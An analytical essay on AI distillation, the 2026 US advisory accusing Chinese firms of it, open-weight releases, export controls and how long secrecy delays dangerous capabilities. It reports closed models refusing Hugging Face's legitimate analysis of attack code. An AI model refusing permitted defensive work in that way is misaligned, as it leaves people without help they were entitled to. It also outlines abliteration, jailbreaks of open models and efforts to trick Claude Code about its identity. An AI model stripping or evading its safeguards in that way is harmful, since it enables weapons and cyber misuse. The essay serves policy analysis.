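To distil a model, a developer asks it many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. The student has its own weights and may be much smaller than the teacher.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Inside a company, engineers can train the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google showed in 2015 how much information these probabilities contain. They used a larger network's probabilities to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, but left out every picture of a 3. After one correction for its tendency to choose 3 too rarely, the small network recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The larger network had given some untidy 8s a small chance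 of being a 3, which was enough for the small network to learn the shape.

Customers of a closed model see few or none of these probabilities. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to work out the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI then restricted what its service revealed. No known method recovers all the weights of a large model from its answers.

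The most useful text for training a student model is usually another model's reasoning, because it shows how to reach an answer. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, but a customer can ask for something similar. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the people behind one campaign had asked its model Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers it had already given. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes another method, in which the customer asks a strong model to mark another model's answers and explain the marks. The explanations show how the strong model finds errors and weighs one fault against another.

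A distilled copy picks up only the abilities that the original model showed in its answers, whereas stolen weights contain all of them, including those that nobody has thought to ask about and those that the developer's filters block. Whoever makes the copy also needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on. But distillation doesn't require a break-in, and it leaves them with a model they built themselves and know how to improve.

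In an April 2026 White House memo, science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can leave the student model without its teacher's safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### How much capability transfers

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it compared two ways of training a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, which had 32 billion weights. A copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent of the problems in a school mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, solved 72.6 per cent. R1 itself, which is about twenty times as large, solved 79.8 per cent.

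Distillation can also work with very little data. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. Its score on the same competition rose from about 27 to 50 per cent after less than half an hour of training on 16 H100 chips.

Competition mathematics is a favourable test, though, because the answers are easy to check and the student had probably already learned most of the mathematics it needed. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley got a much weaker result in 2023, when they trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. The imitations learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Human raters thought them about as good as the original, but they had hardly improved on tests of knowledge and skill that the training examples didn't cover.

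These results suggest that distillation transfers ways of working better than it transfers large bodies of knowledge. It can bring a follower much closer to a leader, but imitation alone is a poor way to overtake one. DeepSeek concluded something similar from its experiment, writing that further advances might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

### The September 2026 advisory

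On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation of American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

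| Company | Period the agencies give | Abilities it allegedly copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, writing, legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, acting as an agent |
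| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The American developers don't allow this use, so the companies allegedly disguised it. They bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and spread their requests over pools of premium subscriptions. When a developer blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

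Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Axios reports. Anthropic said Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts for 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, and that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

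None of the six companies immediately responded to Shepard's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The embassy had dismissed the White House memo in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. American companies also learn from competitors in this way. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

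### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. That is a much stronger claim than saying distillation took place, and their evidence for it is weaker.

Some of the dates don't fit. The agencies list a dozen models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, which it first released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, and GPT-5, which came out that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but that wouldn't explain why the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1, though this doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent.

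The case against Moonshot has a similar problem. The agencies say it took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June, before the government's order forced it to withdraw the model, and again from July 1. Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Unless Moonshot had access by some other route, it had about eighteen days to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, so they can only have affected the last stage of training.

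The amounts of data are also small compared with what an ordinary training run uses. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 3,000 tokens each, they totaled about 10 billion tokens, or about 1/1,500 of the 15 trillion in the earlier example. A small amount of data can still matter, since Muennighoff's 1,000 solutions had a large effect. But Moonshot still had to get the other trillions of tokens elsewhere and train a capable model on them.

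The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, partly because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But that data would have been cheap, since 10 billion tokens cost $150,000 at the $15 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4's output. The more important omission is the money American companies spent creating models that could produce such data.

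Outsiders can't determine how much distillation contributed, because nobody has a version of Kimi K3 trained without Claude's answers to compare with the real one. Distillation probably saved these companies time and money, especially in teaching their models reasoning and programming, but it is much less likely to account for most of what they achieved.

### Countermeasures and their cost to users

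The agencies recommend that developers look for accounts that don't behave like people. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limit, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies also want developers and cloud companies to share what they find, since a campaign spread over several services may look harmless on each one.

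When a developer suspects distillation, it can make its model's answers less useful for training by showing less reasoning, varying their style, or secretly switching the customer to a weaker model. The agencies say it can alter the answers themselves once it has confirmed the abuse.

Trying to catch distillers would also harm some honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million subscribers, of whom 1,000 are distilling the model, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest customer in 200. It would flag 950 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers, so 98 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent. They would include companies that run automated software day and night, and researchers who ask a model thousands of systematic questions to test its safety. If the service silently gave these customers worse answers instead of refusing their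 requests, they might not know to complain and could rely on the answers.

Secretly worsening the answers is also security through obscurity, because it works only while the distiller doesn't notice. The agencies report that the Chinese companies have systems that check answer quality to detect such tricks. Identity checks don't depend on secrecy, but they take some privacy from every customer, and a reseller can get round them by paying people to open accounts. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American government's plans would worry Chinese developers much.

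A developer can prevent distillation completely only by not selling the model to the public. One report suggests that fear of distillation partly motivated the June order against Anthropic, because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this claim rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

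### Why developers publish weights

Some developers release a model's weights as well as letting the public see its answers. ComplexDiscovery explains that a company releasing an open-weight model still withholds some or all of the training recipe. The Smyth Report did the reverse, since it described methods but did not supply a bomb.

Publishing weights makes commercial sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese developers to the telecommunications company Huawei. These developers give the weights away, sell the products and services around them, and benefit when customers come to depend on the whole package. A company behind the leaders also gives up less revenue by publishing, because fewer customers would pay for its model.

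The strategy has won users. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. This figure overstates their share of the whole market, since many OpenAI and Anthropic customers buy directly from those companies. According to the same article, customers are also attracted by the fact that no government can switch off a model running on their own machines. President Emmanuel Macron of France complained about the risk of American models being switched off at the G7 summit in June.

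Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests to analyze the attackers' code because they misclassified the work as an attack. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

### Why nobody can recall a release

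Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't find every copy, let alone delete them all. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get round the model's safeguards with the right prompts, without having to train them away.

Another method, abliteration, needs hardly any training. The user runs harmful and harmless requests through the model and compares the numbers its layers produce. The average difference between the two sets shows roughly how the model represents a request it should refuse. The user then edits the weights so the layers can no longer produce that difference, and the model mostly stops refusing. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

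The developer of a closed model can respond to misuse it detects, including by banning accounts, but it can't cut off someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. In 2026 Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* calls this irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but would still block one only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That is a sensible standard, though it requires somebody to test the model for such dangers before publication.

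### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. The obvious candidates are the chips, the weights before publication, and access to models that stay on a company's servers.

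In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted the export of weights for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule left out open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time, so the only weights it restricted were ones that companies already had good reason to guard. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration isn't enforcing the rule.

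The June 2026 order restricted access instead. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the department had never before treated the use of a model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the government could defend the order by arguing that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the model. It finds little support for this in the existing rules, under which merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The evidence on distillation also offers little support for the argument, since customers have to train their own model and get only a partial copy of the original.

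Neither rule can reach weights that a Chinese company publishes in China. According to an essay in Lawfare, Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. Washington could punish companies that use such models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has floated sanctions over distillation. Sanctions might stop American businesses from using Chinese weights, but criminals who had already downloaded the files would still have them.

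The Chinese government is better placed to stop these releases. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba and other companies about limits on sending weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. It has since proposed new export controls. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets them as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models but doesn't intend to now.

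### Whether secrecy matters when a similar model is free

Keeping the best closed model secret may seem pointless if anyone can download one almost as good. An essay in Just Security argues similarly that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers all over the world share and adapt open models. Secrecy also has drawbacks. The June order, for example, cut off American allies and helped Z.AI advertise its own product.

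Two models can be close on average but far apart in the ability that matters. Moonshot says that its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but claims that K3 is better than Fable 5 at rebuilding software from scratch. The developers with the most computing power will usually reach a new ability first, and most of them keep their best weights closed. If the new ability is finding unknown flaws in software, a delay in its spread gives companies a chance to find and repair those flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

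The effect of restricting access also depends on how much distillation contributes to the quality of open models. If the American agencies are right that it is the core of Chinese development, open models are nearly as good as closed ones largely because developers can buy access to the closed ones. Restricting access to a dangerous ability would then delay its appearance in open models. If the agencies are exaggerating, which seems more likely, Chinese developers would reach many of the same abilities on their own, and the delay would be shorter.

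A government therefore has to judge each dangerous ability separately. Hiding a model protects very little if a downloadable model already has the same ability. Secrecy can still help when no downloadable model has it, but only as long as no other developer publishes one that does. That developer could be a university, because some biology models need little computing power to train. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to assess and reduce risks like all other developers.

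## How much time secrecy buys and what that time is worth

Keeping a model secret protects people only until somebody publishes another model with the same ability. For the abilities that researchers have measured, that has taken roughly three to ten months. The next four countries to build an atomic bomb did so between four and nineteen years after the United States.

### Nuclear and AI lags side by side

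Ord lists when each of the first five nuclear powers tested its first fission bomb and its first fusion (hydrogen) bomb.

| Country | First fission test | Years after the US | First fusion test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | | 1952 | |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

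The 1953 Soviet device got most of its power from fission, and a true hydrogen bomb followed in 1955. Even if the lag is measured to 1955, it was shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the fission bomb. By then the Soviet Union had experienced weapon designers and a plutonium industry, so it did not have to start from scratch.

For AI, researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first scored as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap in ability is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the average lag was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

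The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. It gives models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and also has them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the network. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar figures in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October), covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

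| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, and the gap on its tests has since narrowed, while the gap on Epoch AI's general measure has widened slightly. The lag also varies by model. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models overall, but UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

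Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Two Chinese open-weight models did match or beat five closed ones at attacking web applications in a November 2026 test by the security company A Security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. But A Security tested no models from Anthropic, so the result doesn't show that open models have caught up with the best.

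### Why the lags are not comparable

Each nuclear date marks when one more government got the bomb. An open-weight release gives a model to every government, company and criminal with suitable chips, and nothing similar has happened with a nuclear weapon. The nearest AI equivalent of the Soviet test would be a second company privately matching the leader. Outsiders often can't tell when this happens, because a company may use a model for weeks or months before releasing it.

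The nuclear lags also include years before a country started trying to build a bomb. China decided to build one in January 1955, when about half of its nineteen-year lag had already passed. The fission bomb was a fixed target, whereas the AI figures measure how far followers stay behind a leader that keeps improving.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of secrecy. Access to nuclear material, industrial capacity and politics account for much of the nuclear delay. Open-weight developers trail partly because they have fewer chips, and they would trail further if they couldn't distil closed models. To measure how much delay secrecy adds, researchers would need to compare the same developers with and without access to the leaders' methods and weights.

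Cryptography offers a cleaner case, because the secret was pure mathematics and anyone who found it could use it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a cipher whose encryption key can be public. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented essentially the same cipher in 1977 and published it, so secrecy kept the method exclusive for about four years. AI methods probably stay exclusive for less time, since far more people are looking for them than were working on ciphers in the 1970s.

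### Whether an old model is still dangerous

AI Frontiers argues that even an old bomb transforms a country's position, while a model's value depends on its quality. If that is right, the leader in AI has to keep improving its models to stay ahead. A rival six months behind will match the leader's current model in six months, and the leader will need a better one by then.

A hacking test from December 2026 supports this. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so an attacker who had only that model would not have broken in. A real company would probably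 be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no human defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Nuclear weapons need some renewal too, because the means of delivering them can become outdated even when the warhead needs little improvement to remain dangerous. Britain had a bomb from 1952, but by the 1960s its bombers could no longer count on getting past Soviet air defences, so it bought Polaris missiles from the United States. The missiles entered service in 1968.

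An older model is also good enough for anyone who doesn't have to beat a newer one. AI Frontiers suggests that models a little behind the best may serve for most business, crime and core military work. For example, a fraudster whose model can deceive pensioners can keep using it after better models come out, because pensioners don't become much harder to deceive in the meantime.

The most serious case is a model that could guide a novice to a working virus, because human immune systems don't improve as new models are released. As with nuclear weapons, the danger depends on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and hardly at all on how far it is behind the frontier.

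Whether an old model is still useful for hacking depends on the target. It may fail against a bank that installs every update and uses the newest AI to check its own systems, but it may work against a hospital running ten-year-old software for as long as the hospital keeps that software.

### What a delay is for

AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation time for defenders. Its value depends on how long the preparation takes:

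unprotected time = time to put defences in place − lag

The unprotected time is the time needed to prepare defences minus the lag before open models catch up, or zero if the defences are ready first. Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw, and an open model can do the same six months later. If companies need nine months to repair their software, they are exposed for three months. Secrecy that adds two months to the lag cuts this to one month. But if repairs take only four months, the two extra months give no further protection.

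Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is the best-documented example of a defender using a head start. Anthropic gave Mozilla access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding software flaws, before any comparable model was freely available. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to better models and partly to better ways of directing them and filtering out false reports.

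Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". That may be true of Firefox, which has a large security team and updates itself on most users' computers. It is less likely to be true of a program maintained by one volunteer. The number of bugs repaired also doesn't show how many remain.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests, but by late August anyone could download GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, restricting Mythos Preview had given defenders a head start of only four or five months.

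### Fixes that give flaws away

Repairing a flaw in a program can reveal it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, much as the Soviets did with the two editions of the Smyth Report. Users are at risk until they install the update.

This comparison used to need scarce experts, but AI models can now do it. Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of the 18 recent Firefox fixes that Anthropic gave it. It also built 8 attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and these gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could also turn Firefox fixes into attacks, for about $1,000 each. It could do this after Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but before Mozilla had sent them to users.

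A head start therefore helps only if fixes reach users' machines quickly. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who are slow to update. This secrecy is sensible because it is temporary and supplements a real fix, but it protects users less when a model can work out the flaw from the fix.

In *A year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that models can now find and fix flaws fast enough, and that the hard part is deploying the fixes. After Z.ai released the smaller, cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash, jyn warned that time was running out for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected defenders access to powerful models. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known Chrome flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of human attention and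 $20.40.

### How long a staged release lasts

Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, though a much shorter one. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

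Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws and warn the companies concerned, but rarely enough to repair the software and get everyone to install the update. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts this delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their best hacking models. OpenAI and Anthropic can also change their restrictions as they learn about misuse, which Z.ai can't do for weights it has published.

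By June some commentators thought that restricting models like Mythos Preview was pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open models had closed the gap, and supported a warning from the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that organisations should prepare. The gap was closing, but he was somewhat early in saying it had closed. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, failed in Anthropic's later tests at a kind of attack that GLM-5.3 occasionally managed. An organisation that used the two months between those models well could have repaired a good deal of software.

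### Uses that take longer than months

Medical defences take much longer to develop than software updates. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first regulators approved a fully tested vaccine that December. That was exceptionally fast and relied on years of earlier work on related viruses. Scientists can't use a few months' delay in the spread of a dangerous biology model to develop a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet. Governments could use the time to start stockpiling masks, improving disease monitoring and requiring companies that make DNA to check what customers order, but these measures would take years to complete.

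Developers could use a lead for safety research, as Ord's argument about leaks assumes, but slowing down to do it uses up the lead. If a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and stops improving its model for three months to make it safer, it is one month ahead when it resumes. Safety research that takes a year has to start well before the model is finished.

International agreements have historically taken longer to reach than any lead in AI has lasted so far. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't get an agreement to control them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first test, when five countries already had the weapon. In the 1940s, distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union, partly caused by secrecy, was a bigger obstacle to agreement than the speed of the technology.

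### Deliberation and trust

In 1941 Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt that British scientists were advising their government on how to use an atomic weapon. Roosevelt decided that American scientists should not do the same and gave nuclear policy to a small committee. Bush then told the scientists not to discuss policy at all. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the scientists did much of the most insightful thinking about policy and the politicians spent little time on it. Harry Truman, who ordered the bombing of Hiroshima, learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

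The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt in 1944, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord points out that the plan would have risked little, since spies were already passing the secrets to the Soviets. He also doubts that anyone can say how much it would have helped.

Two years later, in June 1946, the American government proposed the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no country could have used a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would have released its secrets in stages and given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. That August, while the talks continued, the Atomic Energy Act became law and cut off nuclear information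 even to Britain.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw on these years to warn that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. It keeps people with relevant knowledge out of the discussion and makes other countries suspect the motives of whoever holds the secret. But it is uncertain how much harm secrecy did in 1946. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and it is far from clear that a more open American government could have changed his mind.

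The same problems can arise when an AI company or government restricts a model. Legislators have to decide how to regulate abilities they can't examine, and foreign governments have to guess what the United States is doing with them. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, outsiders asked whether the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI checked by collecting about fifteen hacking tests. Some scrutiny is therefore possible without the weights, but only if someone has enough access to run tests.

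### Concentrated power and racing

A restricted release also requires someone to choose who gets the model. A large software company is likely to be chosen, but a volunteer project or a foreign hospital probably isn't. Those with access can find flaws in other people's software as well as their own, so everyone else has to trust them to report what they find. This advantage becomes more valuable the longer the restriction lasts.

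Better security might encourage countries to race. If a rival could steal the winner's weights within a month, the winner's lead would last only a month, and losing would not be a disaster. Good security makes the lead last longer, so each side has more reason to want to win and to fear losing.

But this effect is limited because a rival can also train its own model. If that takes four months, perfect security raises the winner's lead from one month to four. The lead would reach twelve months only if the rival needed a year. Security can also reduce racing, because a developer that expects its model to be stolen has little reason to pause for safety work when the thief could use the unfinished model immediately, without the safeguards. The overall effect on racing depends on whether the leader is cautious and would use the extra time for safety work, or is reckless and mainly drawn by the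 larger prize.

### The open-weights letter and its critics

The companies behind the July 2026 open-weights letter, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, accept that open models have "real and distinct risks" but urge governments not to ban them. Their main security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks. Their best example is Hugging Face, because closed models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In A Security's test, finding each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and at least $9.54 with a closed model, a difference that would matter to a small organisation. Companies can also run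 an open model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

Dario Amodei replied a few days later. CBS News reports that he disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 give his view some support, since its researchers weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards on Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, and obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. It alerted Moonshot but got no answer. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models. Another critic, Henry Papadatos, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics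 in a week and a hospital can't. He says the industry shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly.

Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox without having the model's weights, which supports the critics. The Hugging Face case supports the letter, because a defender can't rely on a model that refuses to help in an emergency. Closed developers could vet defenders in advance and relax the filters for them, but that would help a well-known company more than a small foreign one. The letter's argument is therefore strongest for defenders that American companies are unlikely to approve. It is much weaker for pathogens, because giving more people the model doesn't produce a vaccine.

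### When a delay of months is worth its cost

The same six-month delay can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on the ability. The times in the table are rough.

| Ability | Time a defence needs | What six more months achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a browser that updates itself | Weeks to months | Most of the repairs, if the browser's makers have the model |
| Finding flaws in hospital or factory equipment | Years | Protection for a few of the most important sites |
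| Help with making a pathogen | Years | Six fewer months of danger |
| Outdoing a rival company or state | No end point | A lead that soon needs renewing |
| Anything a free model can already do | | Nothing |

For software flaws, a delay is easiest to justify when software makers have the model and can repair their products in the time available. If the developer keeps the model to itself and no one repairs anything, the delay only makes attackers start later, which makes it hardest to justify.

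Delaying the release of a model that could help people make pathogens may be worthwhile even if no defence is ready when the delay ends. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing the model would add a one in a thousand chance each year of an epidemic that killed ten million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, so a six-month delay would save 5,000 lives on average. The restriction would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh that. It could slow medical research, for instance, which is a reason to withhold only the dangerous ability and let vetted laboratories use it.

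The case for withholding a general-purpose model is much weaker when a company or government only wants to stay ahead. Its rivals will probably have something similar within a year, and until then everyone else goes without the model's ordinary benefits. An open-ended restriction also continues to keep people from using the model after free models have caught up. A developer can avoid this by stating in advance which ability it is worried about and which repairs it is waiting for, then lifting the restriction when the repairs are done or a free model has the same ability.
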